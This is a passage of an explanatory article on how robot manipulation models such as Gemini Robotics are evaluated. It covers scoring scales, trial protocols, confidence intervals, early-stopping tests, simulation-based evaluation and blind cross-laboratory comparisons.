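Someone also has to decide how much each step counts toward a progress score. When the Franka fitted a timing belt in 2025, it scored 0.5 for getting the belt onto one wheel, 0.9 for getting it onto both, and 1.0 after letting go. A machine with its belt on one wheel doesn't run, so a factory would give that step almost no value. In several of Apollo's tests, the robot scored 0.5 for putting the wrong object in the bag, so a robot that ignored the instruction and bagged a random object every time would score at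 least 0.5.

DeepMind's scales were not always consistent, either. If Apollo picked up the egg with the correct left hand but never got it to the tray, it earned 0.67 under the original instruction and 0.50 when the instruction was in Spanish or full of typing errors, so identical performances would look like a 17-point drop caused by the new wording. Another task had a Spanish instruction to unplug an orange network cable, but the printed scale awards full marks for removing the power cable, evidently a copying error. These flaws are small, and readers can find them only because DeepMind published the scales. Neither Chinese outlet gives comparable rules for version 2.5.

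In 2025, DeepMind also sorted failures on long, multi-step jobs by cause. With ER 1.5 as the planner, the failure rate was 22%, with 9 points from wrong plans or instructions, 4 from ending a step too early or too late, and 9 from movements that did not work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, as the planner, the failure rate was 44.5%, with 25.5 points from planning errors. The VLA was the same both times, so the better planner alone cut failures by about half. If DeepMind tested the 2026 VLAs on such jobs with different planners, some of the gain would come from the planner.

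### Practised and new tasks

A task counts as practised if the training data includes examples of the same job, even if the trial differs in details such as exactly where a mug hangs. In 2025, DeepMind set a fairly strict standard for its 12 new tasks, using instructions, objects and starting conditions that did not occur in the robot training data. The tasks included standing a sprig of plum blossom in a glass vase and stamping a sheet of paper.

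Even these tasks were only partly new, since the robot had practised grasping and placing many other things. The transfer of skills between robots in version 1.5 is an intermediate case, since one robot has practised the task and another has to do it. For example, ALOHA's own data came mostly from work on a table top, so the model had to rely on the Franka's demonstrations to take tools off a vertical panel. Models trained on data from a single type of robot did poorly on such tests.

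Neither Chinese outlet reports which of the 2026 tasks the models had practised. Version 2.5 may have practised many of them, since 智东西 describes a model that can learn and complete more than a hundred everyday operations, and DeepMind used Argon to generate practice runs and diagnose failures. This evidence is weak because the tasks a model learns may not be the ones it is tested on.

The question matters most for the five charted tasks on which the earlier model scored 0%. The toolbox lid, which went from 0% to 93%, could have three quite different histories:

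- **Both models practised it.** If they had the same demonstrations, the jump reflects a better model or a better method of training. A company that supplies its own demonstrations could then hope for a similar gain on its own tasks.
- **Only the new model practised it.** The jump then mostly measures the effect of the extra lessons. The July model might have done as well after the same practice, and the 93% predicts little about a lid that nobody has demonstrated.
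- **Neither model practised it.** This would be the most impressive case, because version 2.5 would have had to combine skills from other tasks, and the result would be some evidence that it can do further new tasks.

The second history seems the most likely for at least some of the zeros, given how well the July model did on other fine work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2*, the product page for the July model, advertises that the model can complete a variety of tasks without training on them. A zero on a toolbox-lid task the model hadn't practised is compatible with that claim, which doesn't cover every task, but it would give a buyer an example of a task the model fails without training.

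Google DeepMind has dealt with unequal training before. On the Franka and Apollo robots, it compared version 1.5 with an earlier On-Device model and acknowledged that this was "not an apples-to-apples comparison", because the older model had less training data. For a fairer test, it then trained versions of the new model on the same data from several robots, with and without its new method for transferring skills. The versions with the method did better, and more data could not explain the difference.

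DeepMind could do the equivalent for version 2.5 by giving the July model the same new demonstrations and testing it again. Any gap that remained would come from the model and its training method. The size of that remaining gap might not matter to a company whose job is already among the 200 tasks, since it gets a robot that can close the lid either way, but for everyone else the value of the result largely depends on it.

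The two outlets confirm only that the evaluation kept the 2025 design's use of success rates and had a broadly similar number of tasks. They do not say whether DeepMind again varied the scenes, wordings and movements, wrote a scoring scale for each task, or separated practised tasks from new ones.

### Safety as part of the end condition

A robot that closes a toolbox but knocks over a glass on the way succeeds if the success condition requires only a closed lid, but fails if the condition also requires safety. DeepMind included safety in the condition when it tested the steering mechanism. In those tests, the mechanism increased safe completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people.

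Counting safe completions makes sense because a robot can't score well by freezing whenever somebody comes near. Google reported in July that after a safe stop by ER 2, the humanoid resumes work only once the area is clear. That protects the person, but the robot might never finish if a colleague stays beside it all day. Steering can let it work around the person instead.

To measure safe completion, testers have to decide what counts as safe. They might forbid all contact, allow contact below a certain force, or require a minimum distance that grows with the speed of the arm. They also have to decide what the person does, since somebody standing still at arm's length makes an easier test than somebody reaching for the same mug as the robot. DeepMind's October 2025 report describes an automated method of attacking its own models in which obstacles can move while the robot is working. This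 is closer to a busy workplace than a test with a stationary box. 智东西 does not report what kind of obstacle or person DeepMind used for the steering results, or how close they were.

A robot can complete more tasks safely and still have more accidents. Suppose that in 100 trials it completes the task safely 60 times, stops short 35 times and hits something 5 times. After a software change, it completes the task safely 80 times, stops short 5 times and hits something 15 times. Collisions have tripled even though safe completions have risen. DeepMind's steering is meant to reduce collisions, and there is no sign that it increases them, but only a separate collision rate could rule that out.

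Collisions also differ in severity, and a bumped cardboard box should not count the same as a bruised hand. Testers could grade collisions in robot trials by adapting a scale from DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0, a 2025 set of safety questions in which models rate the likely injury in a written scenario as minor, moderate or severe.

Stopping to ask for help is harder to score. Under an ordinary success rate, a robot that asks for help with a jammed lid scores zero, as does one that forces the lid and breaks the hinge. In July, Parada introduced another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, partly to measure whether the planner can predict that a task is impossible and call for a person when it is uncertain.

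智东西 reports the steering results separately from the gains on the 200 tasks and doesn't mention a safety condition for those tasks. A robot that folded the trousers but brushed against a bystander's arm could therefore pass the main evaluation and fail the safety test.

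## Running the trials and comparing two models

A success rate depends on how the testers run the trials, even when the end condition is written down. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which describes a large testing programme on real robots, reports that the measured rate can swing from 0% to 100% between test runs with the same objects, task and model. If the rate swings upward like this between the baseline's trials and the new model's, the change can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

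*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) proposed rules for preventing this, and several laboratories now follow them. When it was published, many papers gave a success rate and little else, sometimes omitting even the number of trials.

### Putting the scene back

The tester first records a set of starting arrangements, usually as photographs. Before each trial, a screen shows the photograph on top of the live camera image, and the operator moves the objects until the two line up. Both models then start from the same arrangements.

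Kress-Gazit and colleagues had two models fold a shirt from five starting arrangements, five times each. The models succeeded in 72% and 80% of trials. Both succeeded every time from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one model had started mainly from the easy arrangements and the other mainly from the hard ones, the testers would have seen a large difference caused by the arrangements rather than the models.

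Recording the arrangements also helps the team detect changes in the room. After the laboratory was reorganised, the team reran one of the shirt-folding models from four of the same arrangements. It failed all 8 trials, although it had previously succeeded in 13 of 20. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a robot benchmark from Positronic Robotics, found that one model's completion rate changed by 22 percentage points depending on whether a camera and a bin were on the same side or on opposite sides.

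Without a photograph to match, operators place objects by feel and may come to favor positions where the robot does well, which *RoboChallenge* describes as a "sweet spot effect". Someone who has seen the robot pick up a mug easily from one spot may well put it there again. People who recorded the training demonstrations are a particular risk because they know which placements suit the robot, so Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that other people run the tests. If one model gets easier starting layouts than the other, the first camera image of each of its trials will show objects closer together or nearer to their positions in the training data.

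Matching the starts also makes a small number of trials more informative. Suppose each model has one trial from each of 20 arrangements, and the new model succeeds 15 times and the old one 8 times. If the tester ignores the matching, the chance that two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large is about 5%. Suppose also that the new model succeeded wherever the old one did, and from seven other arrangements. Two equally good models would split those seven about evenly, and the chance that one of them would win all seven is only 1.6%. *Mulligan* (2026), a study of how robots can learn from their own attempts, uses this kind of paired test for its real-robot comparisons.

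*Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) excluded five layouts in which a lid started on a mat, because the testers couldn't reproduce them reliably. They made this decision before scoring, so the results could not influence it. That left 28 layouts and 420 trials.

### Alternating the models

During a test, the sunlight shifts, gripper pads wear down, motors warm up and the operator gets tired. If the testers run all the baseline's trials on Monday and all the new model's on Thursday, any such change helps or hurts only one model.

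The remedy is to work in blocks, where the operator sets up one arrangement, runs each model from it once, and then moves to the next. *Rho* (2026), which introduces a VLA, used 30 such blocks per task on the FR3 Duo, a two-armed Franka robot. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) also randomizes the order of the models within each block. This spreads changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention about equally over the models, whereas in a fixed order the second model would always run on slightly warmer motors.

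The tester can spot drift by plotting the results in trial order. If both models get worse through the afternoon, the cause is probably the room or the robot. If all of one model's trials come first, the plot can't separate drift from a real difference between the models.

*Mulligan* compares models only within a round of testing, partly because conditions can change from day to day. To compare early and late versions fairly on a cable-routing task, its testers ran all 15 models from every round together at the end. The same concern applies to Gemini Robotics 2.5, whose baseline is probably the July model. Neither Chinese outlet reports whether DeepMind reran that model alongside the new one in the autumn or reused older scores. If it reused them, the gains would include the effects of anything that had changed in the laboratory since the earlier tests.

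### Keeping the operator from knowing

In a blind test, software chooses the model and the operator sees only a code. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) describes a version in which the software gives each model an alias and shuffles all the trials into one queue. The operator rests between groups of models because tired people make more mistakes.

An operator who knows which model is running can help it without meaning to. The operator sets up the objects and often decides when to end a trial if the robot is stuck, and may give a favoured model another ten seconds. Signs of this bias are that unsuccessful trials last longer for one model than for the other, or that most doubtful cases were scored in favour of the same model. A direct check is to repeat some of the trials without telling the operator which model is running, and see whether the difference between the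 models' results shrinks.

Blinding is difficult when the models move differently. Gemini Robotics 2.5 works 20–30% faster than its baseline, so an experienced operator could probably tell them apart after a few trials. To reduce bias, testers can have the software choose the model only after the operator has set the scene, and have somebody else judge the result from a photograph of the final state.

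### Judging the result and recording every intervention

Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate with the cup, put it on the table and tip it over. Two called the trial a failure and one called it a success. The group recommends that the person who designs the task write the end condition and somebody else apply it, because an outsider notices gaps in the condition.

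*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) reports how often the institute's judges erred. A second group of people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot trials and disagreed with the first verdict on success in 2.3% of them. That error rate is negligible next to a 40-point gain, but it could matter for a three-point gain, especially if the mistakes favour one model.

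Evaluators should also record every time a person steps in. In *Rho*, operators could not correct the robot during a scored trial, but they ended the trial if the robot was about to damage something. Arkhangelskiy allowed only a safety stop, and counted the operation that triggered it as one the robot would never finish. Operators stopped one of his four models in 18.6% of its trials and the other three in 2–4%.

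Leaving out the stopped trials would favor the model that had to be stopped most often. If a robot succeeds in 12 of 20 trials and the operator stops 5 of the others, its success rate is 60%. Leaving out those 5 trials raises it to 12 of 15, or 80%. Readers can sometimes detect the omission from trial totals that fall short of the planned number, or that differ between the models without an explanation.

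Help during a trial is harder to detect afterwards. An operator who nudges a mug two centimetres back into reach may turn a failure into a success. Only a log or a full recording shows the nudge, because the final photograph shows just the completed task. A company planning to run the robot without an attendant needs to know the success rate without help.

### Fixing the number of trials and the version

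Suppose two models both succeed half the time, and a tester who hopes the new one is better stops as soon as the new model leads by two successes. Within 20 trials of each model, the tester gets that result 53% of the time. If the tester instead runs all 20 trials of each and checks only at the end, the new model leads by two or more 32% of the time, so the 21-point difference comes from choosing when to stop.

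This habit leads to uneven trial counts, such as 7 for one task and 13 for the next, and to series that end on a success for the new model or a failure for the old one. Writing down the number of trials before starting is a simple safeguard.

Choosing among versions has a similar effect. Developers save many versions of a model during training and want to publish the best. If five versions all have a true success rate of 50% and each gets 20 trials, the highest of the five scores will average 63%. If the developers compare that score with a baseline that had only one version and one series of trials, they will overstate the gain by about 13 points on average.

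Real differences between the versions can also be large, so it makes sense to choose among them, but the published figure should then come from new trials of the chosen version. If its score falls from 63% to about 50%, luck produced the difference. The Chinese press reports do not indicate how DeepMind chose the version of Gemini Robotics 2.5 that it tested, or whether it used the same trials to choose and to report.

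### What 8 successes in 20 trials can mean

A robot that succeeds in 8 of 20 trials has an observed success rate of 40%. Its true rate, the one it would approach over thousands of trials under the same conditions, could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for success rates, contains every true rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate *p̂* over *n* trials. "Reasonably compatible" means that

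|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The square root is the typical size of the random error if *p* is the true rate, and *z* is 1.96 for a confidence level of 95%. Solving for *p* gives the form in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026), a study of robots working with faulty depth images:

centre = (*p̂* + *z*² ÷ 2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

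half-width = *z* ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*) × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)

For 8 successes in 20 trials, *z*² is 3.84, so the centre is (0.40 + 0.096) ÷ 1.192 = 0.416. The half-width is 1.644 × √(0.0120 + 0.0024) = 0.197, so the interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If testers repeated the 20 trials many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate.

A tester needs about four times as many trials to halve the width of the interval. The table shows this for an observed rate of 40%, which is version 2.5's rate for folding trousers.

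| Successes and trials | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 4 of 10 | 17–69% |
| 8 of 20 | 22–61% |
| 20 of 50 | 28–54% |
| 40 of 100 | 31–50% |
| 160 of 400 | 35–45% |

The Wilson interval also works when every trial fails or every trial succeeds, where the simplest formula gives an interval of zero width. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automated robot training, lists the intervals for ten trials. A score of 0 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%, and a score of 10 out of 10 is compatible with a rate as low as 72%. With 20 trials, a score of 0 is compatible with a rate as high as 16%. The five zeros in DeepMind's charts therefore don't prove that the earlier model could never do those tasks.

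All of this assumes the trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, lets the robot do one job after another without resetting the scene, so a dropped part can spoil the next three jobs. Counting each job as a separate trial would make the interval too narrow. *HolidayFactory 1.0* recommends counting whole runs instead or accounting for the dependence between jobs.

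### How many trials DeepMind may have run

The two Chinese reports give no trial counts, but the rounded percentages in 智东西 put a lower limit on some of them. Version 2.5's 52% for sweeping requires at least 21 trials, because no success rate from fewer trials rounds to 52%. Similarly, the earlier model's 5% with the pastry tongs requires at least 19 trials, and the 93% for the toolbox lid at least 14. These minimums assume that each figure is a simple share of trials, not a weighted average of several variants.

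For the hanging mug, the earlier model's 29% success rate and the new model's 75% would fit 7 and 18 successes in 24 trials each. The 95% Wilson intervals would be 15–49% and 55–88%. Because these don't overlap, the improvement would be real, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 46 points.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, as the Toyota team warns. In *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption*, one method removed the lid of a laboratory dish in 20 of 30 trials and another in 10 of 30. The intervals, 49–81% and 19–51%, overlap slightly, but two equally good methods would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time.

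Detecting smaller differences takes far more trials than most laboratories run. To distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 70%, a tester needs about 356 trials of each model, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. Arkhangelskiy found that 13 well-known papers on robot models typically used 10–20 trials of each model on each task, and that none gave confidence intervals.

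### What 200 tasks can establish

Many tasks with few trials each can still give a precise average. Suppose each model runs 10 trials on each of 200 tasks, or 2,000 in all. With success rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points for a single task, about 2 for the average over all tasks, and about 3 for the difference between the two models' averages. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark with 10 trials per task, reports its main results as averages for this reason and recommends at least 100 trials per task for comparing single tasks.

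Averages for types of task fall in between. At the low end of DeepMind's range, a type that started at 40% would rise to 52%. A tester would need about 270 trials of each model to have the same 80% chance of detecting that gain. Spread over 30 tasks, this is nine trials per task, which is feasible.

Ten trials per task are too few to rank individual tasks reliably. Suppose the robot has a true success rate of 50% on each of 200 tasks. By chance, it would score 80% or more on about 11 tasks and 20% or less on about 11 others. A reader might conclude that the robot is good at lids and bad at cloth when its true success rate is the same for both.

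Luck can also produce large gains on some tasks, which could then be chosen for a chart. If two identical models both have a true success rate of 50% on all 200 tasks, the one labeled new will appear at least 40 points better on about 12 of them after 10 trials each. With 20 trials each, this happens on fewer than two tasks. DeepMind charted seven tasks with gains of 40 to 95 points, and judging by the percentages, some of them probably had about 20 trials or more, so luck is a poor explanation for the set as a whole.

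The smallest of those gains, for the trousers, is less certain by itself. With 20 trials of each model, a rise from 0% to 40% would mean eight successes, all by the new model. If the models were equally good, a result like that would occur by chance only about once in 600 comparisons. But with 200 similar tasks to choose from, at least one such result would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. A second series of trials on the trousers would remove most of the doubt.

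The precise average describes only the tasks in the test. How well it applies to other tasks or objects depends on how many different ones the testers tried and how they chose them. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, makes this point about unfamiliar objects. A hundred trials with the same new mug show how well the robot handles that mug but provide very little evidence about how it handles mugs in general.

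### The Toyota study

Toyota's 2025 study is the best-documented comparison of this kind. It tested whether a model trained on many tasks learns a particular task better than a model trained on that task alone. The team trained general models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, post-trained them on single tasks, and compared them with specialist models that learned each task from scratch. In the main comparison, both kinds of model received the same demonstrations of the task, so extra demonstrations could not explain the result.

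The real-robot trials covered eight tasks on two Franka arms with grippers. Three tasks were short and appeared in the general training data. The other five were long and new, such as fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle, or coring and slicing an apple and then wiping the knife. The testers used image overlays to match the starting scenes, ran the models blind and in random order, and gave each model 50 trials per task in each set of conditions. The study reports a total of 1,800 real trials and more than 47,000 simulated ones. The testers aimed for success rates around 50%, which left room for one model to do better or worse than the other.

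On average, the post-trained general models did better than the specialists on both familiar and new tasks, but the results for single tasks were much less clear. On the five long tasks, the general model's success rate was reliably higher on only two, even with 50 trials each. When the team scored completed steps instead of whole tasks, the difference was reliable on four. The general approach also needed less data. For setting a breakfast table, a general model post-trained on 15% of the demonstrations beat a specialist trained on all of them.

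In the simulated tests, the post-trained general model was the better method overall, but it did worse than the specialist at turning a cup upside down. Average results over 16 tasks would have hidden this. In almost half of 200 trials at turning the cup, the general model never moved from its starting position.

The team acknowledges weaknesses in the study. After the evaluation, it discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real-robot trials would have cost too much, so it checked the effect in simulation, where the difference was small under normal conditions. The confidence intervals also cover only the trained models the team tested. Training is partly random, so a second run on the same data could produce a somewhat better or worse model. To measure that variation, the team would have had to train and test each model several times.

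It warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" when effects are as small as those it found and researchers run the usual number of trials.

### When to stop

Fifty trials per task are more than needed when one model is obviously better, and may be too few when the two are close. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a method that lets testers check the results after every pair of trials and stop early without invalidating the comparison.

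Before the first trial, the tester chooses a maximum number of trials and an acceptable risk of declaring a false winner, usually 5%. A computer then works out whether to stop and name a winner or continue for every possible tally, such as 9 successes against 4 after 12 trials each. STEP spreads the 5% risk evenly over the planned trials, so with a maximum of 50, each check of the results adds at most 0.1 percentage points. An ordinary test repeated after every trial doesn't divide the risk this way, and in the team's simulations it produced false winners more often than its stated limit allowed.

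The table shows some of the results. The team already had the full set of trials and calculated when STEP would have stopped.

| Comparison | Success rates | Trials of each model | STEP decides after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel: early and late version of one model | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning up a spill: unfamiliar and familiar objects | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate: two VLAs | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
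| Stacking cubes in simulation: two models | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

For the carrot task, 100 trials of each model were not enough to show which is better, although a result of 76% against 68% would look well supported in a paper. The team estimated that testers would need to allow for up to 500 trials of each model to be confident, if the true rates were the same as the observed ones. Large differences, such as the mug's 29% to 75%, usually take a few dozen trials or fewer.

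Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended early stopping to progress scores. Their method keeps a running measure of evidence, *X*, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester updates it:

new *X* = old *X* × (1 + *ξ* × (*r*₁ − *r*₀))

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the new and old models' scores between 0 and 1, and *ξ* controls how much each pair counts. The method sets *ξ* before each pair, using only earlier results. If *ξ* is 0.5, a success for the new model and a failure for the old one multiplies *X* by 1.5, the reverse halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. The tester declares the new model better when *X* reaches 20. With *ξ* at 0.5 and no losses, that takes eight wins.

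If the models are equally good, wins and losses balance and *X* does not grow on average. The threshold is 20 because the chance that *X* ever reaches it is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the tester checks the results. If the new model is better, *X* tends to grow, and it grows faster when the difference is large.

The team tried both kinds of score on Toyota's five long tasks. Using success alone, STEP reached a decision on two of them within the 50 trials: the breakfast table after 15 and clearing a counter after 23. With partial credit for completed steps, the new method also reached a decision on the apple task after 29 trials and on cleaning up litter after 36. The bicycle rotor task stayed undecided with either score. The decisions based on partial credit are about progress through a task rather than completion.

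A plain success rate also ignores how long each operation takes. For each model, Arkhangelskiy drew a curve of the share of operations finished within 10 seconds, 20 seconds and so on, counting unrecoverable failures as taking infinite time. With 30 or fewer trials per object, comparing whole curves separated two of the three closest pairs of models, while comparing success rates at a fixed time limit separated none. The ranking still depended on what the tester valued. One model was best at finishing some operations quickly but came third on average time because its slow operations and failures added so much time.

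## Testing in simulation and by outside laboratories

A robot trial runs in real time, and somebody has to put the scene back afterwards. Suppose a laboratory tests two models on 200 tasks, with 20 trials of each model on each task, and a trial takes two minutes including the reset. Then

200 tasks × 20 trials × 2 models × 2 minutes = 16,000 minutes

or about 267 robot-hours. One robot working eight hours a day would need nearly seven weeks. Ten robots would finish in under four days, but they need ten operators, and no two robots behave quite alike.

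This estimate is low because it leaves out repairs and the time to set up each new task. Setup would add 100 hours at half an hour per task. If the average trial took five minutes, as it might for tasks with trousers and ribbons, the trials alone would take 667 hours. Development takes even longer because a team choosing among eight versions of a model has to test all eight.

Developers therefore look for ways to test without the real robot. A physics simulator computes how objects move and touch in a virtual scene that someone has built. A learned video model predicts what the robot's cameras would show. In both cases the VLA is unchanged, and only its input images are artificial.

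### Computing the contacts

In a physics simulator such as MuJoCo, an engineer gives every object a shape, a mass and a friction value. The program advances the simulation in steps of a few thousandths of a second or less. At each step it finds the surfaces that touch, computes the forces that stop them from passing through each other, and moves the objects accordingly. At regular intervals it draws the scene as it would appear from each camera. The VLA responds to these images as it would to real ones.

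In simulation, both models can start from exactly the same arrangement, thousands of trials can run at once, and collisions injure nobody. Simulation works best with rigid objects of known shape, so a hinged toolbox lid is a fairly easy case.

Trousers are hard to simulate. The program has to treat the cloth as a mesh of connected points and keep checking whether any part of the cloth touches another. The result depends on the fabric's stiffness and how its layers slide over each other, which few people have measured for a particular pair of trousers. A small error in the first fold also changes the starting position for the second. Liquids are even harder to simulate because they have no fixed shape and can split into drops and merge again.

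Fine contact is hard to simulate even with rigid parts. A plug may slide in every time if the simulated socket is a tenth of a millimetre too wide, or always jam if it is slightly too narrow. The simulated success rate then depends more on the engineer's measurements than on the VLA.

A VLA trained on real camera images may also fail in simulation because the simulated lighting or textures differ from those in real images, and closing that gap can take experts months. DeepMind also uses simulation to produce training data. A model trained in a simulator may have learned to exploit that simulator's errors, so testers should not evaluate it only there.

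### Predicting the camera images

In December 2025, DeepMind's robotics team published a test of the second substitute, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The team started with Veo 2, a Google model that generates video from text, and trained it further on robot recordings. The adapted model takes the current camera images and the next positions of the robot's arms, and generates the images the cameras would record as the arms move there. Nobody has to enter a mass or a friction value, because the model learned from examples how objects move, such as that a banana moves with the gripper holding it.

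For each trial, the team supplied the first images from the robot's four cameras, one above the table, one at the side and one on each wrist. The VLA output its movements in one-second chunks, the video model generated the resulting views, and the VLA responded to those. The video model generated all four views together as tiles of one picture, because a VLA cannot act sensibly if the overhead camera shows a banana in the gripper and the wrist camera shows the gripper empty. The trial ended after eight seconds, and a person judged from the video whether it had succeeded.

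The team tested eight versions of DeepMind's on-device VLA on five tasks for the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The tests used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, which the team also ran on real robots. Including further tests with altered scenes, the study covers more than 1,600 real trials.

The video model ranked the eight versions accurately. Its predicted success rates were too low, but they rose roughly linearly with the real ones.

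To create the altered scenes, the team changed the overhead picture with an image editor and used Veo to generate the other three views. The changes added a coloured cloth as a background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The team then recreated the scenes with real props. For the best version, the video model predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar objects the most, and the real trials supported this.

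The team measured errors in the predicted order with the mean maximum rank violation. For each item, this metric takes the largest real difference between that item and any other that the prediction wrongly ranks above or below it, then averages these differences over all items. Suppose three models have real success rates of 30%, 50% and 60%, and the simulator predicts 10%, 30% and 25%. The simulator has swapped the second and third models, whose real rates differ by 10 percentage points, so the differences are 0, 0.10 and 0.10, and the average is 0.067. A perfect order scores 0, and swapping two nearly equal models raises the score only slightly.

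The result for the altered scenes was 0.06, and the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Both figures are encouraging, but they come from a handful of conditions. Comparing versions was less informative for unfamiliar objects, because every version did badly.

The videos also helped explain failures. When instructed to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which was in its training data. An engineer who sees this would collect more examples of unfamiliar objects rather than work on its grasp.

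Some of the generated videos were physically impossible. In one, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. The team reports that small objects and prolonged contact remain difficult, and that it still aims to generate videos of a minute or more with all the views consistent. Gemini Robotics 2.5 tasks such as tying a bow or folding trousers involve constant contact and would probably take longer than eight seconds, so a simulator that ranks models correctly at putting grapes in a box may not do so at these tasks. Veo 2 dates from 2024, and newer video models may have fewer of these faults.

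The method is already useful in safety testing, where finding a single dangerous behaviour is valuable even if the predicted rates are inaccurate. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot touched a person's hand beside the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors lying inside. The team repeated these scenarios with real props, and the real robot made the same mistakes.

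### The right order with the wrong rates

A simulator can rank models correctly and still get every success rate wrong. Suppose a video model spoils one in three attempts that would have worked, perhaps by making the object vanish from the gripper, and does so equally often for every VLA. Three VLAs with real success rates of 80%, 60% and 30% would then score 53%, 40% and 20%. These scores correlate perfectly with the real rates, but a buyer who relied on the 53% would badly underestimate the best model.

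A simulator can also get the size of an improvement wrong. In this example, the real gain from 60% to 80% is 20 points and the simulated gain is 13, but the relative improvement is 33% in both cases. If the simulator took 20 points off every rate, the gain from 40% to 60% would still be 20 points, but the relative improvement would be 50%. A developer could not get a trustworthy figure like DeepMind's 30–100% from a simulator that had been shown only to rank accurately.

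Even the ranking of models is reliable only if the simulator's faults affect them all about equally. Suppose one VLA handles objects with many light touches and succeeds in 70% of real trials, while another grabs once and succeeds in 60%. If the video model wrongly shows 40% of the first one's successes and 20% of the second one's as failures, they score 42% and 48%, and the worse model ranks higher. A new model that moves differently from its predecessors therefore needs new tests on real robots.

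Testers can correct a simulator's average success rate with a modest number of real trials. Suppose the simulator predicts an average of 35% over 10,000 scenes. The testers pick 100 of those scenes at random and run them on a real robot. The robot succeeds in 52% of them, while the simulator predicts 38% for the same scenes. Adding the 14-point difference to the overall average gives an estimate of 49%. The uncertainty still comes mostly from the 100 real trials, but it shrinks if the simulator and the robot usually agree on individual scenes.

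### Blind comparisons at seven universities

Simulation reduces the time needed on real robots, but the developer still controls the test. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives that control to outside evaluators. An evaluator at one of seven universities asks a central server for two models. The server picks them at random and sends only the network addresses the robot needs to reach them, so the evaluator doesn't know which models they are. The evaluator can choose any scene and instruction, and runs both models from closely matched starts. The evaluator then gives each model a progress score from 0 to 100, votes for the better one and explains the vote in writing.

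Only the two trials within a pair have to match, so a laboratory in Montreal doesn't need the same table, mugs or lighting as one in California. This removes much of the work of a standardised test and makes the test conditions far more varied.

To turn the votes into a ranking, a standard method called the Bradley–Terry model gives each robot model an ability, *θ*, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*θ*B − *θ*A))

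A computer calculates the abilities that make the recorded votes most likely. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B beats C twice for every loss, the formula implies that A would beat C six times for every loss, or in 86% of comparisons. The formula can therefore rank two models that were never compared directly.

The formula treats every comparison alike, although a task that is far too easy or too hard for both models hardly separates them. Atreya and colleagues extended it by assuming that the tasks fall into a few hidden types:

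chance that A beats B = sum over types of (share of the type × chance that A succeeds × chance that B fails)

A model's chance of success depends on its ability, the difficulty of the task type, and an adjustment for models that are unusually good or bad at that type. The computer estimates all of these from the votes, so nobody has to label the tasks.

The network made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven models, all on the same kind of single Franka arm with a gripper. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five models on each task, for 4,284 trials in all, and the team ranked the models by their average progress. Atreya and colleagues found that the ranking from paired votes was closer to this full ranking than one from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per model. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

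This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the votes and the full ranking come from the same tasks and scenes, whereas the conventional test used its own. It is good evidence that results on a few fixed tasks don't reliably predict performance on a wide variety of tasks, but weaker evidence that voting is better than averaging progress scores, which also worked well.

Votes also depend on more than task completion. Evaluators often gave two models the same progress score but still preferred one, sometimes because it moved faster or more confidently. A ranking only compares the models with each other, so the best of seven may still fail most of the time.

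### Scores from 2026

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories, between 17 September and 28 October 2026. The project hired up to 30 full-time operators. It tested five vision-language-action models and three general AI models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7) without extra training on the tasks.

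No model succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any of six categories, which included picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling soft materials. About 31% of trials succeeded on tasks that evaluators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

In a separate set of tests, the five VLAs first received 100 demonstrations of each task, which operators had recorded on the same robot in the same place. Each VLA then had 25 trials per task, with five tasks per robot. The table gives the average success rates.

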